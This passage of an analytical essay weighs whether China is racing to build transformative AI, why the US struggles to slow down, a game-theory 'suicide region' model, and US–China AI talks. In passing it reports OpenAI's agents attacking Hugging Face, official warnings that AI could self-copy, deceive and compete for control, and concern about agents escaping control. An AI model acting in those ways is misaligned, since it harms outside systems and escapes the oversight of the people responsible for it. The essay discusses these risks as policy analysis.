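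Two other policies look more like racing. RAND reports that China is building a national network to pool computing resources from public and private data centres. Officials can use the network to give ordinary companies cheap computing, but it could also make gathering chips for one large project easier. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software by itself, the Chinese government was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). Zhipu, also called Z.ai, said in August that it had matched Mythos. The Chinese state can evidently move fast on a frontier capability once it sees a threat to national security.

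### What the laboratories say they want

Chinese AI labs are much more explicit about AGI than the government is. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. DeepSeek hopes to at least double every department to become a "driving force" in AGI, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. By Qian's figures, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, so doubling would bring it to only a tenth of what Anthropic had then.

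Some of these ambitions clearly amount to building transformative AI. Chen Deli, who represented DeepSeek at a conference in November 2025, said AI might eliminate most jobs within 10 to 20 years, according to Vedomosti. He added that one could measure the AI revolution's success by whether it replaced the vast majority of jobs. He meant this partly as a warning, and he wanted AI companies to tell the public which professions would disappear first.

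Zhipu has gone furthest towards research automation. In July 2026 its co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves, a plan he called the "Touch High Project", Mint reports. He also promised "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research on how AI makes its decisions. Zhipu's Hong Kong listing raised less than that, so the company would need a lot more money to keep the promise. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

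Founders have reasons to exaggerate their ambitions, especially to investors. Zhipu plans to fund its AGI work by listing shares in mainland China, and it will sell more shares if buyers believe in the goal. Tang's speech to his staff is better evidence, because he used it to assign the company's work for two years.

The same people sounded much less confident in January 2026, at a summit at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Speakers gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years, and one said even that might be "highly optimistic", according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Lin Junyang, who led the work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He said Chinese companies used most of their compute to serve existing users,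 while OpenAI and others put huge amounts into next-generation research.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful. He thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese, because Chinese firms had come from behind in industries such as electric cars. But he said they would need better chips, more business customers and more basic research. He thought they were very good at using a limited number of chips efficiently, but still too cautious to invent the next approach.

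Tang said in January that the American lead might be growing, because American companies had many models they hadn't released. By the summer he seemed to have changed his mind. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable, then the best American model, in early 2027. Tang replied that it "won't take that long", the Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, so at the usual pace one would match it in January 2027. Tang was predicting that China would follow slightly faster than usual, not that it would overtake the United States, since Anthropic would have released a better model by then.

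So poor odds haven't made Chinese laboratories quit, and some are now investing in the technology most likely to change those odds.

ChinaTalk describes Chinese AI labs as rushing to release their models, which suggests that they are competing for customers as much as for AGI. A lab that thought it was close to automating its own research would have a reason to keep its strongest model to itself. But start-ups that depend on new releases to attract investors might release models quickly even if they were racing to build AGI, and they can keep using a model for research after releasing it.

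### The case that China is running a different race

Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, describes the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they are convinced of AI's importance but not fixated on a machine that can do everything. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), he says they are treating AI as they treated computers and the internet, as a technology that becomes more powerful when it spreads through society. He grants that some Chinese founders talk about AGI, but says that for the most part it isn't their overriding goal.

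Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson that whenever there is an accident or breakthrough, Americans immediately ask whether it means AGI is close. He thinks China's political leaders look at the same events without that conclusion in mind. Transformer argues that American companies promote the idea of a race partly to win government contracts and avoid regulation, and that the idea may rest on basic misconceptions about what China wants.

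Chinese scientists also seem to imagine a different route to AGI from the many Americans who expect a sudden explosion of intelligence from software that improves itself. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Qian writes that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to require interaction with the physical world, for example through robots. A government that shared this view would have less reason to fear losing everything in a few months, and less reason to hurry if its rival paused.

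If this reading is right, an American slowdown wouldn't prompt Beijing to start a crash programme. Officials would keep pursuing their adoption targets, and laboratories would keep improving their models about as fast as their chips allow. China could still gain ground this way.

This reading fits the state's documents better than it fits the laboratories, though, and even the state is less relaxed than the reading suggests. Sheehan himself says AI is now by far the technology that Chinese leaders care about most. R. David Edelman, who discussed the question with Chan, agrees that "race" oversimplifies things, but he thinks the idea is more deeply built into Chinese policy than into American policy. He says American politicians often use the idea to justify what they already wanted to do. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI the main battleground of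 the rivalry with the United States, according to Mint.

### The case that China lacks chips, not ambition

Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics calls himself an outlier because he thinks Chinese companies take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He told Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal, and that other laboratories discuss self-improvement in calls with investors. The companies see themselves as fast followers. They expect American laboratories to solve the hard safety and security problems, and plan to use the solutions.

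On this reading, China's interest in factories and efficient models is largely a result of its chip shortage. A company that lacks the chips for a huge training run has a reason to say that huge training runs aren't necessary. Qian similarly thinks that each country's vision of AGI reflects what it already has, which for China means a strong manufacturing industry and few chips. That vision might change if the shortage ended. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to both the industry's constraints and Beijing's priorities, which makes it hard to say how much either one matters.

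The refusal of H200s is the fact hardest to reconcile with this reading, but it may only show that the state and the laboratories want different things. Lin's January complaint about compute suggests that the companies would have used the chips if Beijing hadn't discouraged the purchases.

The state could adopt the laboratories' view. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, and notes that the range of acceptable opinion can shift quickly. A company or government that expects AI to stop near human level can tolerate being six months late, but it might not if it came to expect AI to go far beyond that level. Beijing reacted to Mythos after one American demonstration in one field. A similar demonstration of automated research could have a much larger effect, particularly if the United States then slowed down and gave China time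 to respond.

Much of the evidence for this reading is what companies say about themselves, and what a laboratory's leaders want doesn't determine how much compute they get. Even if Liang and Tang wanted to race, they would need chips that Huawei can't yet make in large numbers.

### What evidence would separate the two readings?

China's current behaviour doesn't show whether it is racing to build transformative AI. A country that mainly wants AI in its factories would build cheap, efficient models and trail at the frontier, and so would a country that wants to win the race but has few chips. The two would act differently if circumstances changed.

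| If this happened | A different race | Too few chips |
|---|---|---|
| China got many more advanced chips | Most would go to users and industry | Much of the new compute would go to frontier research |
| A Chinese laboratory made a breakthrough in automated research | It would release the model quickly | It would keep the model and use it for research |
| The United States clearly slowed down | Chinese spending on research would follow its earlier trend | Spending would jump |
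| Beijing revised its AI plans | More targets for adoption | A target or a budget for AGI |
| AGI began to look close | Chips would stay spread among companies | The state would pool them for one project |

The most informative evidence would probably be how a laboratory used extra chips. Suppose it has 100 units of compute, with 80 serving users and 20 for research, and then gets 50 more. If it kept the same proportions, its research compute would rise from 20 units to 30, and by the square-root rule its research would speed up by about 22%. If it already had enough compute for its users and put all the new chips into research, its research compute would rise to 70 units and its research would speed up by about 87%. Outsiders might be able to see part of this difference in the size of its next training runs.

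Beijing could provide such a test by letting the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong into the mainland. A large allocation to one or two laboratories would be much stronger evidence of ambition than a few shipments meant to keep start-ups alive after the new American limits on rented compute.

Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run until January, but this is a poor test of how China would respond to an American slowdown. Other American companies are still training, and the limits on rented compute took effect in the same month as Anthropic's announcement. If Chinese laboratories advance more slowly this winter, the reason may be that they have fewer chips or fewer answers from American models to copy. A jump in their research spending despite the new limits would be stronger evidence that they are racing.

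The evidence so far suggests that at least some Chinese laboratories aim to build transformative AI and that the state does not yet. An immediate national sprint is therefore unlikely, but one could still follow an impressive American result, because the state has shown with Mythos that it can adopt an aim quickly.

### How Beijing answered the calls for pacing

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September 2026. The next day the Global Times, a nationalist state-run newspaper, wrote that the essay looked reasonable but had a "hidden agenda" against China's AI industry, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded to talk of a slowdown by saying that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI.

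The Global Times covered the subject again on Wednesday, in Qi's article presenting pacing as another way to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said people who find it harder to stay ahead want everyone else to slow down. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments hadn't bought them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, thought Americans were assuming other countries would treat the US the way the US would treat them.

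The charge of containment has some basis. In the same essay, Amodei asked for tighter chip controls and other measures to hold China back. A reader in Beijing could see this as a proposal for the United States to slow down at its own pace while staying ahead. The charge of insincerity is weaker. Ma predicted that no company would slow down, but OpenAI had already paused some of its training that summer, and Anthropic postponed its next model two months later.

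Chinese officials worry about AI, including about losing control of it. In 2025 China's internet regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and compete with humanity for control, Mint reports. The regulator's 2026 update, published two days after Amodei's essay, said AI was increasingly capable of deception. Xi Jinping said in July that humans must always keep AI under control. That month the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published a commentary by Wen (2026), *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a tool of people"). In mid-November the journal went further and warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication, according to jacquesthibs.

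But Chinese officials rarely conclude that China should slow down. The Qiushi article in November didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy. Chen Yixin's long article on the dangers of AI, published the day after Amodei's essay, didn't mention pacing. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he was mainly concerned with political control, foreign threats and dependence on foreign technology. One of his fears was that countries ahead in AI would cite national security to restrict technology, which would give China a reason to catch up.

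Slowing AI development can be discussed publicly in China, however. In February 2026, seven months before Amodei's essay, the party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), interviewed Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He said it would be better to slow the pace slightly and lay a solid foundation for safety than to rush and put humanity in danger. The state-run China Daily published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026), with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Zeng was speaking as a scientist, and he placed a particular duty on developed countries with advanced technology, some of which his interviewer had just described as going at full speed. A Chinese newspaper can more easily print a call for caution when the Americans are moving fastest.

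Beijing's response therefore gives little reason to expect that China would slow down voluntarily because the United States had. It is weaker evidence of how China would respond to a proposal without new chip controls, because Amodei's proposal included them. Attitudes in Chinese laboratories could also change. Some Chinese engineers told Mint that the danger still seemed remote because their technology was at an early stage, and Qian suggested that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things. If so, Chinese researchers may start to see them when their own models reach the same level. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so with the usual lag a Chinese laboratory could have equally capable agents in the first half of 2027.

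## Why is it hard for the country ahead to slow down?

After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States was leading in AI "by a lot". A longer lead makes it safer for a country to slow down, but Trump hasn't drawn that conclusion. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as saying "whoever wins SI wins", repeating his September line with the administration's new name for AI, SI (superintelligence).

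### What American officials have said

Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded differently to the September calls for pacing. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Johnson ruled out a moratorium and said AI companies could regulate themselves, Qi reports. Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, thought laboratories should be responsible for what they create but that the country had to stay ahead. He held OpenAI's management, rather than its agents, responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, and said laboratories could slow down at any time, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

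Trump has since softened his position a little. After the Shenzhen meeting, he said he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not to any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". He also said that he and Xi both wanted moderate regulation for safety.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so Johnson was rejecting something Amodei hadn't asked for. Bessent's position leaves companies free to slow down, so it is closer to Amodei's than it first appears. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so leaving the decision to each company makes a slowdown less likely.

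### How large a lead would be enough?

When Qian visited Washington, several people told him that stricter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead, making it more comfortable with pacing. Qian asked how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei wrote in his September essay that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible". That goal can never be met, because a larger lead would always be better.

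Qian concludes that the obstacle to slowing down is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have consistently tested months behind American ones, but Americans still worry that the tests miss some hidden advantage. One possibility is the large amount of data China's government can collect. Qian replies that only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, that platforms such as WeChat stop outsiders from copying their content, and that Chinese companies have little reason to exchange data with each other. Chinese and American labs therefore start from largely the same, mostly Western, internet. Someone who accepts this can still worry about China's engineers or power stations instead, and Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

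The best reply to Qian is that nobody knows exactly how far behind China is, so the United States needs a wide margin. This is a good argument, but the margin it calls for can be calculated. Suppose the government estimates the lead at nine months and wants to be 95% sure of staying at least two months ahead. If the errors in its estimates follow a normal distribution, the lead it needs depends on the size of a typical error (one standard deviation).

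| Typical error in the estimate | Lead needed | What it could give up of nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 2 months | 5.3 months | 3.7 months |
| 3 months | 6.9 months | 2.1 months |
| 4 months | 8.6 months | 0.4 months |

If its estimate of the lead had an error of four months, the government would be right to refuse almost any slowdown. But it could make room for one by learning more about Chinese AI. Reducing the error to two months would allow 3.3 more months of slowdown, about as much as doubling the American compute advantage would add to the lead under the conversion rule at 13-fold growth.

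Some reasons for not slowing down don't depend on the length of the lead. If Chinese spies stole the best American model, or a Chinese laboratory discovered a much better training method, an 18-month lead could disappear as quickly as a nine-month one. Someone who opposes slowing down for these reasons is implying that no lead would be long enough.

### Rivals at home

American laboratories also compete with each other, and the gaps between them are much smaller than the gap between the two countries. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol 30 days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, while Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months. If either laboratory stopped work for two months, it would probably fall behind the other but stay ahead of every Chinese laboratory. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks OpenAI and Anthropic now dominate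 the frontier and that other companies will struggle to catch them.

The laboratories were also hurrying before China was close behind. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, about ten weeks later. No Chinese company had released a comparable product by then.

In both of his essays, Amodei says commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom on safety. He hopes to counter it with a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. When people join Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice.

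The race to the top works best for the company in front, which gives Anthropic a reason to stay there. Amodei concedes that a company can also set a good example from second place, and that being ahead speeds up the rest of the industry. thezvi considers this a bad bargain, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence in return for safety practices that he finds inadequate.

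A laboratory's leaders may want to slow down and still feel unable to. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than people. He said, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that researchers would have to depart from the "default path", though Meta is one of the companies on it.

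Competition from China is partly commercial too. A JPMorgan analysis quoted by Qi found that China was competing aggressively "on cost, openness and distribution" even though the United States led in capability. An American laboratory could lose business to a cheap Chinese model that was months behind the frontier, so it has a reason to keep offering a clearly better one.

American laboratories are probably rushing mostly because they compete with one another, and Washington lets them mainly because it fears China. A law that applied to every American laboratory would remove much of the domestic pressure, since no company would lose customers to an American competitor by obeying. The argument about China, the one officials use against such a law, would remain.

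Neither pressure is irresistible, since Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run despite its competitors in both countries.

### Leading because the rival seems more dangerous

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper by David Tan subtitled "The Suicide Region", explains why fear of a disaster might not slow a race to build AI at all. His full model follows a race over time, but a single decision is enough to show the main idea.

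A country can deploy a dangerous AI system now or let its rival do so. Let V be the value of winning, I the cost of deploying and D the damage from a disaster, which harms both countries. The letter π now stands for the probability that a country's AI works safely. If the country leads, it can expect

π_self × V − (1 − π_self) × D − I

If it lets its rival lead, it wins nothing and still suffers from any disaster that the rival causes:

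−(1 − π_rival) × D

Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the advantage of leading:

π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival)

In Tan's main case, a disaster is equally likely whoever leads, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect a country's choice about whether to lead. He calls this the cancellation effect. But if a country thinks its own AI is safer, a worse potential disaster gives it more reason to lead.

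In the next table, winning is worth 10 and deploying costs 1.

| Own AI safe | Rival's AI safe | Damage from a disaster | Value of leading | Value of letting the rival lead | Advantage of leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 100 | −2 | −10 | 8 |
| 90% | 90% | 1,000 | −92 | −100 | 8 |
| 90% | 80% | 100 | −2 | −20 | 18 |
| 90% | 80% | 1,000 | −92 | −200 | 108 |
| 80% | 90% | 100 | −13 | −10 | −3 |

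In the first row, the country deploys even though it expects to lose 2, because it would expect to lose 10 if its rival went first. This is the suicide region, where rational countries deploy AI that they expect to do more harm than good. Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change the decision. Both countries would do better if neither deployed, because each would get zero.

If the country thinks its rival is ten percentage points less safe, the advantage of leading rises from 8 to 18. It rises to 108 if the disaster is also ten times worse. The people most afraid of AI can therefore have the strongest reason to build it first, as long as they trust their own side more than the rival. Leaders in both countries can believe their own side is safer, though at most one side can be right.

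American officials and executives reason this way. Frudd reports that in November Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic makes a similar case for competing with other American companies, since it hopes to build AI more carefully than they would.

The argument depends on how safe a country's AI is compared with its rival's, which is hard to check. After the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, Americans have reason to consider their own AI less safe than they did before. According to the last row of the table, a country that considers its own AI less safe than its rival's should let the rival go first. But governments rarely trust a rival that much, and if Americans lowered their safety estimates for both countries equally, they would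 still have a reason to lead.

The simple version also assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the first country waits. Suppose there is only a chance q that it will. With the numbers in the first row, waiting is worth −10 × q, which is better than −2 if q is below 20%. A long lead could keep q that low for several months, because the rival couldn't yet build the system. The model therefore gives a country with a long lead little reason not to wait, unless that country believes its lead could vanish without warning.

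Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two countries can keep cooperating if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Their model describes countries deciding whether to race, while Tan's starts with the race under way and each side expecting the other to speed up. The Chinese state doesn't yet seem to be sprinting, so the more hopeful model may still fit. It would fit less well if each government spent a few years citing the other's speed as a reason for its own.

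Tan also predicts that "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten humanity's existence, won't slow the race, because the prize for winning stays the same. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The attack on Hugging Face helped persuade Amodei and OpenAI to go more slowly, but it didn't persuade Trump. Tan suggests removing the incentive to deploy too early by making developers liable for the damage or having the winner share the prize.

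### The German bomb and the missile gap

The United States once kept racing after the danger from its rival had shrunk. It built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would do so first. In *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, the historian Richard Rhodes describes how American investigators read German physicists' papers in Strasbourg in late 1944 and concluded that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project around then because the original reason for it was gone. Almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had other purposes, including the war against Japan.

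In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960, as the historian Christopher Preble recounts in *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap*. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful, fewer than the United States had. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

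Neither case closely matches AI. Germany's bomb project had stalled, but Chinese AI keeps improving. Anyone can test a published Chinese model, while Americans in 1960 had to guess how many missiles the Soviets had hidden. Missiles keep most of their value if their owner stops building more, whereas a lead in AI shrinks when the leader stops and the follower doesn't. Today's officials fear losing a real lead, which is more reasonable than fearing a gap that doesn't exist.

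If the danger from China receded, AI companies would still have other reasons to continue, including investors, customers and hopes of curing diseases. Similarly, the Manhattan Project still had the war with Japan as a reason to continue after the threat of a German bomb receded. Evidence that China had fallen two years behind would weaken the main argument against a slowdown, but it might not cause one.

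### Slowing down together

The leader could slow down without losing its lead if the other country slowed down equally. Suppose the United States is nine steps ahead and both countries slow from one step a month to half a step. The gap stays at nine steps, but China would need 18 months instead of nine to cover it. Both countries would have more time to make AI safe.

Amodei put global coordination third in his September plan, after independent evaluators in American companies and coordination among democracies. The most modest level of global coordination is exchanging warnings about accidents, and he has welcomed the White House's agreement with China to set up a channel for this. A more ambitious level would be an agreement on the pace of AI development. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also mentions a global pause while governments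 negotiate such an agreement, but calls the agreement "unlikely".

The more ambitious levels need inspections, and how hard they would be to carry out depends on what the agreement limits. Large data centres are hard to hide, since they take up a lot of land and use as much electricity as a town. But inspectors who counted the chips in one wouldn't know whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

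A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, such as the waiting period in Amodei's proposed law, would be harder still to check. An inspector would need to know which model wrote a piece of code and what the code was for, but code for the next model can look much like any other code. Domestic evaluators with nearly as much access as employees might be able to tell. But a Chinese evaluator with that access at Anthropic would see the secrets Anthropic is trying to keep from China, and DeepSeek would have the same objection to an American evaluator.

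*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk that draws on research by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. Penalties could range from sanctions to destroying a violator's infrastructure. The speaker cites arms-control treaties as precedents but acknowledges that inspectors would struggle to distinguish dangerous from harmless work.

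Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control treaties suit AGI badly and suggests alternatives, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Such a cartel would leave much of the problem unsolved, because the same model can write software for a bank or for a cyberattack.

IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities, and to work out in advance how to check that each side is following them. If an accident later convinced both governments that they had to slow down, they could act without first spending years developing inspection methods.

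### Would unequal compute help or hinder a deal?

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known agreement between unequal rivals. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, and Japan 315,000. Many Japanese naval officers resented the lower limit, but Katō Tomosaburō, who led Japan's delegation, saw that his country couldn't win a building race against the much richer United States. The treaty gave Japan a better ratio of battleship tonnage than it could expect without one. The United States and Britain also agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made their larger fleets less threatening to Japan.

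A similar deal on compute would be harder for China to accept. Japan got 60% of the American limit, while a freeze at the present ratio of about 7 to 1 would give China 14%. Washington would not accept an equal limit, because it would eliminate the lead that compute provides. If the limit halved American compute and left China's unchanged, the ratio would fall to 3.5 to 1, and by the conversion rule the American lead from compute would shrink from about nine months to six.

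China's choice would depend partly on what it expected without a deal. Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that the gap in compute will widen over the next few years. If so, even an unequal freeze could leave China better off than no agreement. But Chinese leaders who expected their own chip industry to take off in the 2030s wouldn't want a long freeze. The United States would have the opposite preferences, so a short freeze might be the easiest to agree on.

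Unequal compute also makes cheating by the country with more compute much more dangerous than cheating by the other. In Parrack's example, the United States has nine units of compute and China has one. If both promised to use only half a unit for frontier research, China could cheat by using its whole unit. That would double its research compute and, by the square-root rule, make its research about 1.4 times as fast. The United States could cheat by using all nine units, 18 times the limit, which would make its research about 4.2 times as fast.

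| Country that cheats for a year | Speed if it normally advances one step a month | Extra steps gained |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1.4 steps a month | 5 |
| United States | 4.2 steps a month | 39 |

The United States could therefore accept imperfect inspections of China, especially if it started nine steps ahead. China would need strong proof that American laboratories were keeping to the limit. On these numbers, reassuring China would be harder than checking whether it cheated, although discussions in Washington usually focus on Chinese cheating. One way to reassure China might be to let inspectors confirm that most American chips were serving customers, if they could do so without seeing any secrets.

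However, the naval treaty limited the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers but not of cruisers, so the navies began competing to build cruisers. A limit on compute could similarly push both countries to compete harder on algorithms, which are much easier to hide than ships. The treaty also lapsed at the end of 1936, after Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

### Asking for cooperation while restricting chips

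Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", but the controls give China a reason to distrust the offer. China's Commerce Ministry said the November limits on rented compute violated understandings between Trump and Xi, and it threatened unspecified countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

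Beijing hasn't acted on the threat so far. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that American manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but still had "many options". Xi also has domestic reasons to avoid a quarrel before the 2027 party congress. China can evidently keep talking while the United States restricts its chips, though this may depend on how strictly Washington enforces the new rules.

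The United States could in principle trade chips for limits on AI, much as it traded fortifications for limits on battleships. But it couldn't take the chips back if China broke the agreement. It could sell them in small batches and stop if inspectors found violations, but each batch would still narrow the compute lead that makes Chinese cheating tolerable. If the United States won't relax its chip export controls at all, it needs to offer something else, such as help with safety research or a share in AI's economic benefits.

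### The US–China dialogue

Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and set up an emergency hotline. Bessent told CNBC he wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including agents that escape control. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

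The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both sides to use the September talks to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. It thought it would be foolish not to test whether China was willing, though it didn't expect a treaty.

The agenda has been narrower than that. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. He also expected them to use a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. A week later, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

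Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major action. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations even with a human formally in charge.

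Bessent separated the agreement from the race, telling CNBC that keeping humans in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead. Rules on military use and warnings about accidents are the easiest subjects to agree on because neither requires anyone to slow AI development.

The two governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that round, Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the US–China AI dialogue discuss next?") that the two countries take up a more demanding subject, what developers must do before they release a system. Shared testing requirements could add some delay in both countries, and inspectors could check test results more easily than the speed of research. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami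 in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
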